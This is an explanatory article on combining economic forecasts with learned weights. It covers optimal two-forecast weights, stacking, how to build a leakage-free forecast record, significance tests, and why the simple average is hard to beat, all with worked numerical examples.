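# Combining many forecasts with learned weights: constrained regression, complete subset regressions and random projections

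## The forecast combination problem and its terms

Forecast combination turns several forecasts of one quantity into a single forecast. Central banks do this routinely. Norges Bank, the central bank of Norway, runs about 600 statistical models of growth in the country's mainland economy. According to *A SMARTer way to forecast* (Bowe, Friis and colleagues, 2023), the bank scores each model on its past errors, with recent errors counting for more. It drops the models with poor scores, keeping at most 20 in any one round, and averages the rest with weights inversely proportional to their scores. It does this first within families of similar models and then across the families. The system is now a fixed part of the bank's forecasting routine, according to Robstad's slides, *A Smarter way to forecast*.

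Other institutions start from forecasts made by outsiders. The European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks banks, institutes and other experts about growth, inflation and unemployment. The bank received 62 responses to the January 2026 round and 53 to the July round (ECB, 2026).

Suppose a central bank has a hundred forecasts of next quarter's growth. It can take the *simple average*, which gives every forecast a weight of 1/100, or it can learn the weights from how the forecasts performed in the past. Producing the forecasts is the first stage, and learning the weights is the *second stage*. In the second stage, the bank decides which forecasts to use, how much weight to put on each, and whether to add a constant to correct for the whole group's tendency to be too low or too high.

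### Errors and how to score them

The *target*, y, is the quantity being forecast. The *candidate forecasts*, f₁ to f_N, are the N available forecasts of it. The second stage learns from the *forecast record*, a table with one row for each of T past periods. Each row holds the N forecasts made for that period and the outcome that followed.

Each forecast in the record has an error, e = y − f, which is positive when the forecast was too low. Three properties of these errors matter for combining. The *bias* of a forecast is its average error, and its *error variance* measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. The *error covariance* of two forecasts measures how far they miss in the same direction at the same time. Covariance is the easiest of the three to overlook because it can't be calculated from one forecaster's track record alone.

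The usual score is the *mean squared forecast error* (MSFE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome on data not used for fitting. In the algebra below, MSFE means the expected value of that squared difference, which we can only estimate from real data.

The MSFE has three parts. Write the outcome as y = m + u, where m is the best forecast that anyone could have made from everything known at the time, and u is the surprise that remained, with mean zero and variance s². Since no forecaster can see u coming, it has no correlation with the gap between m and the forecast f. The expected squared error therefore splits:

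MSFE = s² + b² + Var(m − f)

The first term is noise, the second is the squared bias b², and the third is the variance of the forecast around the best possible forecast. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, uses a shorter form, squared bias plus error variance, in which the error variance includes the noise.

A forecaster who is one point too low every quarter has an error variance of zero and an MSFE of 1, and adding one point to each forecast removes the error. Variance is harder to remove, but weights can reduce it because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Noise can't be removed. The same surprise affects all the candidates, so s² is part of every error variance and every error covariance.

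### The optimal weight for two forecasts

The theory of learned weights begins with John Bates and Clive Granger's 1969 article, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001). They argued that anyone who has two forecasts of the same event and wants to forecast well should keep both, whereas most statisticians and businessmen try to find the better one and discard the other. The discarded forecast "nearly always contains some useful independent information". It may use variables that the other one ignores, or assume a different form for the relationship between the variables.

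Take two unbiased forecasts with error variances v₁ and v₂ and error covariance c. Put weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. Granger (2001) explains why he and Bates made the weights add up to one: if both forecasts are unbiased, the combination is then unbiased too. Its error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂, so its MSFE is

w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂ + 2w(1 − w)c

The course notes *Combination of Forecasts* go through the calculus. The derivative with respect to w is 2wv₁ − 2(1 − w)v₂ + (2 − 4w)c. Setting it to zero and solving for w gives the optimal weight on the first forecast:

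w₁ = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

The second derivative is twice the denominator, and the denominator is the variance of e₁ − e₂. It is positive unless the two errors always move in lockstep, so the solution really is a minimum. Putting w₁ back into the MSFE gives

minimum MSFE = (v₁v₂ − c²) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

For example, let v₁ = 1, v₂ = 1.5 and c = 0.8. The optimal weight on the first forecast is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, which leaves 0.22 for the second. The resulting MSFE is 0.86/0.9, or 0.956. The first forecast alone has an MSFE of 1, so mixing in some of the worse forecast helps slightly. The simple average has an MSFE of (1 + 1.5 + 1.6)/4 = 1.025, which is worse than using the first forecast alone.

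Much depends on the covariance. The table keeps the two error variances at 1 and 1.5 and changes only c.

| Covariance c | Weight on forecast 1 | Weight on forecast 2 | MSFE, optimal weights | MSFE, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.788 | 0.825 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.956 | 1.025 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 1.125 |
| 1.1 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.967 | 1.175 |

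When the errors are uncorrelated, the combined forecast's MSFE is 40% lower than the better forecast's, with little difference between optimal and equal weights. The gain shrinks as the covariance rises, reaching zero at c = 1. In general, the gain over the first forecast is (v₁ − c)²/(v₁ + v₂ − 2c), which is zero only when c = v₁. The second forecast's error is then the first's plus uncorrelated noise, so the second forecast adds nothing. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, describes the no-gain case as one in which a forecast is already the best possible, but c = v₁ is a weaker condition, requiring only that the first forecast make the second redundant.

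Past that point the optimal weight on the worse forecast turns negative, because the two errors are so alike that subtracting some of the worse forecast cancels part of the error in the better one. Lee, in *Combining Forecasts with Many Predictors*, compares this to pairs trading, in which an investor buys one share and sells a closely related one short.

If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the simple average is the optimal combination whatever the covariance of their errors. If the errors have common variance v and correlation ρ, the MSFE of the average is v(1 + ρ)/2.

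What does a wrong weight cost? The MSFE rises with the square of the mistake:

MSFE at weight w = minimum MSFE + (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)(w − w₁)²

In the running example, a weight that is 0.1 away from the optimum raises the score by only 0.009, and any weight between 0.5 and 1.06 on the first forecast beats the simple average. Weighting each forecast by the inverse of its error variance, which ignores the covariance, puts 0.6 on the first forecast and gives a score of 0.984. Norges Bank's rule uses the inverse of the root mean squared error, which keeps the weights closer to equal. Here it puts 0.55 on the first forecast and gives a score of 1.002.

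The term *optimal weights* refers only to weights computed from the true values of v₁, v₂ and c. In practice the forecaster doesn't know these values and estimates them from averages of past squared errors and of past products of errors. A least-squares regression of e₂ on e₂ − e₁ without an intercept gives the same weights, a link that Granger and Ramanathan built on in 1984. Learning weights from a limited record adds forecast error, which is called *estimation error*. It can easily cancel a gain as small as the one above. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) starts from that possibility in examining the *forecast combination puzzle*, the repeated finding that the simple average matches or beats estimated optimal weights.

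### Bates and Granger's trend lines

The formula also assumes unbiased forecasts, and one of Bates and Granger's examples shows why that matters. They forecast an output index for the British gas, electricity and water sector with a linear trend and an exponential trend. Clements reports a later re-analysis of the forecasts for 1950 to 1965, in which the squared errors add up to 263.3 for the linear trend and 84.4 for the exponential trend. A weight of 0.16 on the linear trend and 0.84 on the exponential trend reduces the total to 78.8, whereas equal weights would have given about 110.

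As in the running example, a clearly inferior forecast gets a small positive weight. But both models were biased. On average, the straight line was 2.1 index points too low and the exponential curve 1.1 too high. The re-analysis corrected each forecast by adding the average of its own past errors, using only information available at the time. After correction, the exponential curve alone scored 77.0, better than the original combination. The best weight on the straight line was now −0.22, which gave a total of 72.6.

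Some of the apparent benefit of combining therefore came from offsetting one model's bias against the other's, and adding a constant corrects bias more directly. Both sets of weights also make combining look more accurate than it would have been in practice, because they were calculated from all sixteen years of errors, including years a forecaster at the time had not yet seen.

### More than two forecasts

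With N candidates, the error variances and covariances go into an N × N matrix Σ, with the variances on the diagonal. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, give the general formula, which Newbold and Granger worked out in 1974. Writing ι for a column of N ones,

w = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι)

The optimal weights are the row sums of Σ⁻¹, divided by their total so that the weights add up to one. The minimum MSFE is 1/(ι′Σ⁻¹ι). In the running example, the row sums are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.2, which gives weights of 0.78 and 0.22, as before.

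At the optimal weights, every candidate's error has the same covariance with the combination's error. If one candidate had a lower covariance than the rest, moving a little weight towards it would reduce the MSFE, so the weights would not be optimal.

The formula needs two variances and one covariance to combine two forecasts, but 100 variances and 4,950 covariances to combine a hundred. Twenty years of quarterly forecasts provide only 80 rows of data, and a covariance matrix estimated from 80 rows for 100 forecasts has no inverse, so the formula cannot produce weights. With somewhat fewer forecasts than rows, the inverse exists, but small changes in the data change it greatly. Most methods for learning weights are designed to cope with this shortage of data.

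### Finished forecasts and raw predictors

The literature often uses the same terms for two different inputs: finished forecasts of the target, such as those the ECB collects, and raw predictors, such as oil prices, interest rates and business surveys, which somebody still has to turn into a forecast. Norges Bank's system has both. In 2023 its models drew their predictors from a database of 1,638 variables and produced 600 finished forecasts of growth.

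Finished forecasts and raw predictors can both be stored as a table with T rows and many columns, but only the forecasts are all in the units of the target. Each forecast is also already a reasonable guess at the target, so it makes sense to average them or to require their weights to add up to one. An oil price in dollars and an interest rate in per cent are not guesses at growth, so requiring their coefficients to add up to one would be meaningless.

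The two inputs also differ in the information they carry. A made-up example illustrates Granger's 1989 argument, which Wallis sets out. Suppose growth is z + x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where everyone knows z, and x₁ and x₂ are independent pieces of news, each zero on average. One analyst sees x₁ and the other sees x₂. If z is 2 and both pieces of news are worth 1, each analyst forecasts 3, so every weighted average of their forecasts is also 3. Someone who saw both pieces of news would forecast 4. Adding a third forecast based only on public information, which would be 2, makes it possible to recover 4 as 3 + 3 − 2. Without that forecast, the second stage would receive the same inputs whether the analysts saw two separate pieces of good news or the same one.

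Going back to the raw predictors is often impossible. Lee points out that the models and data behind survey forecasts are usually unknown. Even where the predictors are available, a single regression on all of them has the same shortage of data as estimating the large covariance matrix, because its estimation error grows with the number of predictors relative to the number of periods.

Regression weights, like the earlier optimal weights, take finished forecasts as input. *Complete subset regression* (CSR) and *random projection regression* were invented for raw predictors. In CSR, a forecaster with K predictors runs every regression that uses exactly k of them and takes the simple average of the resulting forecasts. Random projection regression replaces the k chosen predictors with k randomly weighted sums of all K, and again averages the forecasts from many regressions. Both methods create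 their own candidate forecasts, which is one reason people confuse the two kinds of input. They can also be applied to finished forecasts, but this is a new use, and results obtained with raw predictors do not necessarily hold for it.

Optimal weights and regression weights came from forecasting research, where the main papers appeared in 1969 and 1984. In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers developed a closely related method called *stacking*, which fits the second stage to forecasts for data that the first-stage models had not seen. Econometricians introduced complete subset regressions in 2013, and the random versions came later.

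## Preparing the record of past forecasts and testing on it fairly

Learned weights depend on the errors in the forecast record. If those errors come from the quarters the forecaster used to fit each model, they are too small, and the most flexible models look best.

Suppose growth in eight successive quarters is 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.1, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.0 per cent. Model A forecasts the next quarter's growth as the average of the last four. Model B fits a cubic curve through the last four quarters and extends it one quarter ahead. A cubic has four coefficients, so it can be made to pass exactly through any four quarters' figures.

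At the end of quarter 4, model B's errors on the four quarters used to fit its curve are all zero, while model A's are −0.1, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. Least squares with weights that add up to one therefore gives B a weight of 1 and A a weight of 0. The table shows what happens next, with both models refitted each quarter.

| Quarter | Growth | Forecast A | Forecast B | Error A | Error B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
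| 5 | 2.1 | 2.100 | 5.6 | 0.000 | −3.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 2.125 | 0.0 | −0.225 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 2.000 | 2.0 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.125 | 4.0 | −0.125 | −2.0 |

The MSFE is 0.04 for A, 4.99 for B and 1.25 for the simple average. Refitting doesn't fix the combination, because B fits its last four quarters perfectly every time and so still gets all the weight. Weights learned from the errors in the table would be 0.99 on A and 0.01 on B, and a forecaster could use them from quarter 9 onwards.

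Ordinary regressions have the same problem, though less visibly. When two regressions are fitted by least squares to the same rows and one contains all the other's predictors, the larger one gets a weight of exactly 1, even if its extra predictors are random numbers. Its in-sample errors are uncorrelated with its predictors, so the covariance between the two regressions' errors equals the variance of the larger one's errors. When that holds, the smaller regression's forecast adds nothing to the combination.

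### Wolpert's stacked generalization

*Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) gives the general remedy, which applies to learning algorithms of any kind. The method starts with m examples, each with inputs and a correct output. It sets one example aside, trains every algorithm on the other m − 1, and has each predict the output of the one set aside. These predictions and the correct output make one row of a new table. Repeating this for every example gives m rows, in which every prediction is for an example the algorithms were not trained on.

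Another algorithm, at what Wolpert calls level 1, learns from the new table how to turn the predictions into a final answer. To predict a new case, the user retrains the original algorithms on all m examples and passes their predictions to the level 1 algorithm. In forecasting, the new table is the record of past forecasts, and the level 1 algorithm is the second stage.

Several familiar methods are special cases. Picking the model with the lowest cross-validation error is a level 1 rule that copies one column of the table, and the simple average is a rule that does not use the table. Wolpert thought both rules "extraordinarily dumb" and expected more sophisticated ones to do better, perhaps much better.

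I would not carry that expectation over to economics.

Wolpert mostly assumed noiseless data, but economic data are noisy, and 80 noisy rows can't support a complicated rule. He also admitted that choosing the algorithms at either level was still "black art". Breiman (1996), in *Stacked Regressions*, settled on a simple level 1 rule, least squares with non-negative weights. Others have added levels, including Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*.

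### Building the record for a time series

Leaving out one example at a time suits examples that have no order. In a time series, it would mean training a model on data from 2021 to forecast 2020. Ersoy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Regression for Time-Series*, point out that information from the future can leak into both the individual models and the weights. The following procedure prevents both leaks.

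1. Pick a first forecast date that leaves enough earlier data to fit the models.
2. Fit every model using only the data available on that date. This includes choosing its variables, scaling them and setting any penalties.
3. Store each model's forecast, along with the date.
4. When the outcome becomes known, add it to the row.
5. Fit the second stage to the completed rows.
6. Apply the weights to the current forecasts, store the combined forecast, move on one period and return to step 2.

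The procedure uses up data quickly. With 120 quarters of data and 40 set aside for the first fit, there are 80 rows of one-quarter-ahead forecasts. If the second stage needs 20 rows to estimate its first weights, 60 combined forecasts remain for testing. Survey forecasts don't need the fitting in step 2, since the forecasters made them at the time.

In step 2, an expanding window keeps all past data, while a rolling window drops the oldest observation each time a new one arrives. Ersoy and colleagues recommend a rolling window for volatile series or where recent history matters most, and an expanding window where the trend or seasonal pattern is stable. The second stage requires the same choice, but its record is usually so short that dropping rows loses a large share of the data.

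### How future information gets in

Standard K-fold cross-validation shuffles the rows into K groups and predicts each group from the others. With quarterly data, most held-out quarters then have neighbours on both sides in the training data. Because neighbouring quarters resemble each other, a flexible model can do well by interpolating between them, which is much easier than forecasting.

Shuffling the observations doesn't always invalidate cross-validation. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on forecasting software, cites a proof by Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo that K-fold cross-validation remains valid for a pure autoregression, a model that uses only the target's own past, if its errors are uncorrelated. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) explains that K-fold fails when the model is misspecified, and offers a version that removes several observations on each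 side of the held-out one. That version still trains on later data, so it can help to choose a setting within the past but can't show how a forecaster would have done at the time.

Leaks also occur without shuffling. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained a neural network on 1,462 days of temperatures. When they cut the series into short overlapping input windows before dividing it into training and test data, some windows straddled the boundary. In ten-fold cross-validation with the days kept in order, this made the error look up to 20.5% smaller than dividing first did. With a single split in time, the difference was typically under 5%. The study used one series and one type of model, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

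Preparing the data can also leak future information. Scaling a predictor by its mean and standard deviation over the whole sample lets later values affect earlier rows, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that smoothing and decomposing a series can have the same effect. Ersoy and colleagues scale the data separately within each training window.

Pretrained forecasting models are harder to test fairly because the forecaster doesn't control their training data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through 22 such models and found that only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of them. Avoiding the datasets a model was trained on isn't enough, because a model trained on German share prices through the pandemic crash has learned something about American share prices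 in the same months.

Language models can reproduce outcomes from their training data instead of forecasting them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a language model often gave past economic figures almost verbatim, even when instructed to respect a historical cutoff. For pretrained models of either kind, the record is safe to use only after the training data end, which may leave very few rows.

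### Revisions, long horizons and gaps

Statistical offices revise GDP for years after they first publish it, so a model fitted today to data for 2015 uses numbers that nobody had in 2015. *Vintages*, copies of the data as they stood on each past date, solve this problem. *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, assembles them for seven quarterly series. Publication dates also matter. The paper shows that gross domestic income, a measure of the economy based on incomes, is less useful for forecasting GDP because it comes out late.

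The forecaster also has to decide which release of GDP counts as the outcome. A later release is usually more accurate, but waiting for it delays every row in the record.

For forecasts several periods ahead, the most recent rows are incomplete because the outcomes aren't known yet. At the end of 2025, GDP for the fourth quarter isn't out, so the weights for four-quarter-ahead forecasts can only use forecasts made in the third quarter of 2024 or earlier. Each horizon needs its own record. Successive four-quarter-ahead forecasts are also affected by most of the same surprises, so 80 rows of them contain much less information than 80 independent forecasts would.

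Survey panels have gaps because forecasters join, leave and skip rounds. Least squares needs rounds in which every forecaster answered, and a panel of 60 may not have any. One approach is to keep only the regular participants and fill their remaining gaps with the panel average for that round, adjusted by each forecaster's usual distance from the average, estimated only from earlier rounds. If someone is missing from the current round, refitting the weights without them is safer than scaling up the other weights, because each weight depends on who else is in the combination.

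Missing forecasts also distort track records. A forecaster who skipped the pandemic quarters will have a low average error because those quarters were hard to predict, so comparisons should cover the same rounds. Deleting everyone who has since left the panel makes its past accuracy look too high if the poorer forecasters were more likely to leave.

Near-duplicate forecasts make the weights erratic. Suppose the errors of two forecasts have a covariance of 1.01. If their error variances in the record are 1.00 and 1.04, the optimal-weight formula gives 1.5 to the first forecast and −0.5 to the second. If the variances are swapped, so are the weights. When both true variances are 1.02, either set of weights raises the MSFE by only 0.02, as long as the forecasts continue to move together. But if one forecaster changes method, the combination magnifies the new disagreement. Averaging near-duplicates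 into one column avoids this. It also prevents a simple average from counting one model several times because it has several versions.

### Choosing a setting inside the past data

Many second-stage methods have a setting, such as the strength of a penalty or the subspace dimension k, that the forecaster has to choose without looking at the test period. This requires running a smaller forecasting exercise within the past data.

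Suppose we have 60 completed rows and ten possible penalties. For each penalty, we fit the second stage to rows 1 to 40 and forecast row 41, then fit it to rows 1 to 41 and forecast row 42, and so on up to row 60. This gives 20 errors per penalty. We choose the penalty with the lowest average squared error, refit on all 60 rows and forecast row 61. Once row 61 is complete, we can add it to the other rows and repeat the process. Forecasts several periods ahead need a gap between the fitting rows and the row to forecast, as in the main exercise.

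*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) chooses its settings either with this kind of inner exercise or with five-fold cross-validation within the past data. To save computing time, it updates the settings only at intervals.

Trying every setting on the test period and reporting the best one makes a method look more accurate than it is. For example, if 20 settings all have a true MSFE of 1, and their measured MSFEs vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest will average about 0.91, an apparent gain of 9% that is due entirely to chance. Results for neighbouring settings are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller. A chart of the MSFE against k is still useful for showing how sensitive a method is to k, but a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which k would give the lowest MSFE.

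*Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) chooses settings in one period and tests them in a later one. The results were similar in both periods, so the choice of settings had not made its models look much more accurate than they were.

### Testing whether a difference is more than luck

Even in a clean test, one method may beat another by chance. The usual check is the Diebold-Mariano test, from *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). For each of P test periods, take the difference between the two squared errors:

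dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ²

Let d̄ be the average of these differences. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/P)

where V is the long-run variance of dₜ. For one-period-ahead forecasts, V is usually just the ordinary variance. For forecasts h periods ahead, it also includes twice the covariances between values of dₜ up to h − 1 periods apart, to allow for the surprises they share. If the two methods are equally accurate, DM is roughly standard normal in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The test also works with other measures of loss, such as absolute errors, and the forecast errors can be biased or correlated with each other.

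Suppose the simple average has an MSFE of 1.00 over 60 quarters and learned weights have an MSFE of 0.92. If dₜ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and no correlation over time, DM is 0.08/0.065, or 1.24, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The same 8% gain would need about 150 quarters, or more than 37 years, to reach that threshold. Many real comparisons of combination methods have far less data.

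Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that at longer horizons the estimate of V is often negative in samples of realistic size, which leaves the statistic undefined. Estimators that guarantee a positive value avoid the problem.

#### When one method contains the other

The simple average is a special case of learned weights, since the second stage could choose 1/N for every forecast, and this affects how to interpret a test that compares the two. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) considers a small model and a larger one that contains it. If the extra coefficients are zero, estimating them still adds noise that raises the larger model's MSFE, so the expected difference between the two scores favours the small model.

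Write f₁ for the small model's forecast and f₂ for the larger one's. Then

e₁² − e₂² = −2e₁(f₁ − f₂) − (f₁ − f₂)²

When the extra coefficients are zero, the first term on the right averages about zero, but the second is never positive. Clark and West add its average size back and test whether the mean of

e₁² − e₂² + (f₁ − f₂)²

is above zero, using one-sided critical values of 1.282 at the 10% level and 1.645 at the 5% level. They ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra coefficients were zero. A test at the 10% level should then reject in about 10% of cases. The unadjusted test rejected in under 1% in the median set, and the adjusted one in about 8%. An unadjusted test is thus so cautious that it can easily miss extra predictors that do matter.

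The adjusted test can also mislead someone who only wants the better forecast. Suppose the simple average has an MSFE of 1.00, learned weights have an MSFE of 1.03, and the squared gap between the two forecasts averages 0.06. The adjusted difference is 1.00 − 1.03 + 0.06 = 0.03 in favour of the learned weights. If that difference is significant, it is evidence that the best weights are not equal, even though using the estimated weights raised the MSFE by 3%.

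Clark and McCracken (2007) show in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models* that this can happen even when the larger model is true, if its extra predictors add little. When the extra predictors reduce forecast error by as much as estimating their coefficients increases it, the best forecast is an equal average of the small and large models' forecasts.

Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, distinguish two approaches to testing. West's approach concerns models at their true parameter values, while Giacomini and White's compares forecasts as people actually make them, with estimation error included. The second approach is the relevant one for deciding whether to replace the simple average. It allows a Diebold-Mariano test even when one method contains the other as a special case, provided the estimation window doesn't keep growing.

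### Stacking forecasts of US GDP growth

Ersoy and colleagues follow much of this procedure. Their candidate forecasts come from three penalised regressions (lasso, ridge and elastic net), a support vector machine and several random forests, which average many decision trees. In the second stage, they require the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. They compare weights that minimise squared errors with weights that minimise absolute errors, which are less sensitive to a few extreme quarters.

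The first tests use simulated data with 200 periods and 200 predictors. Only three predictors matter in the sparse designs, while all of them matter in the dense designs. The second stage is trained on 60 rows, and each simulation ends with a single test forecast. The table gives the average absolute error over 100 simulations.

| Simulated data | Best single model | Stacking on squared errors | Stacking on absolute errors |
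|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, normal noise | 1.543 | 1.611 | 1.611 |
| Sparse, frequent extreme values | 2.765 | 2.693 | 2.686 |
| Sparse, non-stationary | 2.434 | 2.469 | 2.487 |
| Dense, normal noise | 2.561 | 2.822 | 2.808 |
| Dense, frequent extreme values | 9.700 | 9.873 | 10.078 |
| Dense, non-stationary | 18.197 | 17.284 | 17.064 |

Stacking beats the best single model in two of the six designs and is never more than about 10% worse. This is useful because the best model varies by design and a forecaster wouldn't know it in advance. The table hardly supports the slight overall advantage that Ersoy and colleagues see for absolute errors. Absolute errors do better in three designs and squared errors in two, and most of the gaps are tiny for an average of 100 forecasts.

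The GDP data start in 1970 and include 228 variables. The test period is the last 30 quarters, which include the pandemic, and the models forecast one and four quarters ahead. Elastic net and ridge did well in normal times but worse during the pandemic, while lasso did better around the crisis. The two kinds of stacking performed similarly until the pandemic, when stacking on absolute errors did far better. It also tended to spread its weight over more models. Ridge received more weight in the one-quarter forecasts, and random forests received more in the four-quarter forecasts.

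Ersoy and colleagues suggest running both versions and treating a gap between them as a sign of an extreme event. The idea is plausible, but it rests on a single crisis, and a few pandemic quarters can dominate an average over 30. The study reports no significance tests and no data vintages. It also doesn't compare its results with a simple average of the same models, so it can't show whether learning the weights improved the forecasts.

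## The simple average and why it is hard to beat

Every learned combination has to beat the simple average, the comparison that Ersoy and colleagues left out. The simple average needs no forecast record, so a forecaster can use it from the first round of a new survey. It also comes with a guarantee in every period. If f̄ is the average of the N forecasts, then

(y − f̄)² = average of (y − fᵢ)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

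Suppose two analysts forecast growth of 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, and the outcome is 2.2. Their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.29. Both forecasts are 0.5 away from their simple average of 2.0, so their average squared distance from it is 0.25. Subtracting this from 0.29 gives 0.04, the squared error of the simple average. Since the average squared distance can't be negative, the simple average's squared error is never larger than the forecasters' average squared error, though the best forecaster's can be smaller.

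### The median and the trimmed mean

One extreme forecast can move the average a long way. Suppose five forecasts are 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4 and 6.1. Their mean is 2.8, higher than four of the five. The median, or middle forecast, is 2.0. A *trimmed mean* drops the same number of forecasts from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end gives 2.1. A *winsorised mean* replaces each extreme forecast with the nearest remaining one before averaging, which gives 2.12.

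This protection raises the MSFE only slightly when there are no outliers. Suppose 20 forecasters each have an error variance of 1, with 0.8 from an error they all share and 0.2 from independent, normally distributed errors. Averaging reduces the independent part to 0.01, and the median reduces it to about 0.015. The MSFE is then 0.810 for the mean and about 0.815 for the median.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the mean or the median is better. Wang and colleagues cite one study that found no significant difference between them, and others that favour one or the other. They also cite Jose and Winkler, who found trimmed and winsorised means most useful when the forecasts vary widely. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series, a median of four simple models came sixth, and an equal-weighted combination came third on the yearly series.

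### The combination puzzle

In 1989, Clemen reviewed more than 200 studies of forecast combination and found that simple averaging often did better than more complicated weighting. He asked why it worked so well and when other methods would work better.

Stock and Watson (2004) coined the name "forecast combination puzzle" in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They used quarterly data for 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from individual predictors were unstable and on average did worse than an autoregression, but combinations of them often outperformed it. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, responded least to each forecast's recent performance. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain if economic relationships are stable.

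The simple average's success is puzzling because, if the forecaster knew the true variances and covariances, the optimal weights could never do worse. The average can do better than learned weights only because the forecaster has to estimate them, or because the weights that were best in the past are no longer best.

### The cost of learning the weights

With two forecasts, a wrong weight adds D times the square of the mistake to the minimum MSFE, M, where D is v₁ + v₂ − 2c. When a forecaster estimates the weight by least squares from T past periods, the estimate has a variance of about M/(TD). The expected addition to the MSFE is therefore

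D × M/(TD) = M/T

D cancels out, so as a share of M the cost doesn't depend on how similar the two forecasts are.

With N forecasts whose weights add up to one, there are N − 1 free weights, and each adds about M/T:

expected MSFE of learned weights ≈ M × (1 + (N − 1)/T)

This is the expression in Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, a major revision of Elliott's 2011 paper. They call it the best case for least squares, since it assumes unbiased forecasts and a covariance matrix that never changes. If L is the percentage by which the simple average's MSFE exceeds M, learning the weights pays only when

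L > (N − 1)/T, or equivalently T > (N − 1)/L

In the running example, with error variances of 1 and 1.5 and a covariance of 0.8, the simple average has an MSFE of 1.025, compared with 0.956 for the optimal weights. L is about 7%, so the break-even point is about 14 periods. With 20 forecasts and the same L, the break-even point is about 260 periods, or 65 years of quarterly data.

| Loss from using the simple average (L) | 2 forecasts | 5 forecasts | 20 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
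|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 200 | 950 | 4,950 |
| 5% | 20 | 80 | 380 | 1,980 |
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 190 | 990 |
| 20% | 5 | 20 | 95 | 495 |

*Periods needed before learned weights match the simple average.*

These numbers are slightly too favourable to learned weights, because the approximation understates the loss in accuracy from estimating the weights when T is not much larger than N. With normally distributed errors, the loss is (N − 1)/(T − N), which adds N periods to every entry.

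A noisier target also delays the break-even point. Suppose larger unpredictable shocks add 1 to both error variances and to the covariance in the running example. The optimal weights don't change, and the simple average's MSFE is still 0.069 above the optimal MSFE. But the optimal MSFE is now 1.956, so L is only 3.6%, and the break-even point doubles to about 28 periods.

### When equal weights are optimal

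Sometimes L is zero, and learning the weights adds error without any benefit. This happens when every row of the error covariance matrix Σ has the same sum. Weights are optimal when every forecast's error has the same covariance with the error of the combined forecast. For the simple average, that covariance is the forecast's row sum divided by N, so equal row sums make equal weights optimal.

The best-known case in which the simple average is optimal is when all forecast errors have the same variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation. With 20 forecasts, an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the simple average has an MSFE of 0.81. Weights learned from 80 quarters would have an expected MSFE of about 1.07, which is worse than the MSFE of 1 from using any one of the forecasts alone.

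Equal weights can be optimal even when forecasts differ in accuracy. Suppose three forecasts have error variances of 1, 1.2 and 1.4. The error covariance is 1.0 between the first and second, 0.8 between the first and third, and 0.6 between the second and third. Each row of the covariance matrix sums to 2.8, so equal weights are optimal, with an MSFE of 0.933. The third forecast is the least accurate, but its errors covary least with those of the other two.

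*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the analysis to forecasts of whole probability distributions. If all the candidates have the same expected score, the best fixed weights maximise expected disagreement among them. These weights are equal under a further assumption. The paper treats equal performance as a plausible default when a forecaster is unsure which candidate is better.

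### Estimation error and random weights

The standard explanation of the puzzle comes from *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009). Smith and Wallis attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights from a limited record, and support this with simulations and a reexamination of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. When equal weights are optimal, the MSFE of learned weights exceeds that of the simple average by roughly the average squared gap between the two combined forecasts. They find that this effect is not large, but in the Stock and Watson example the simple average's advantage was also too small to matter in practice.

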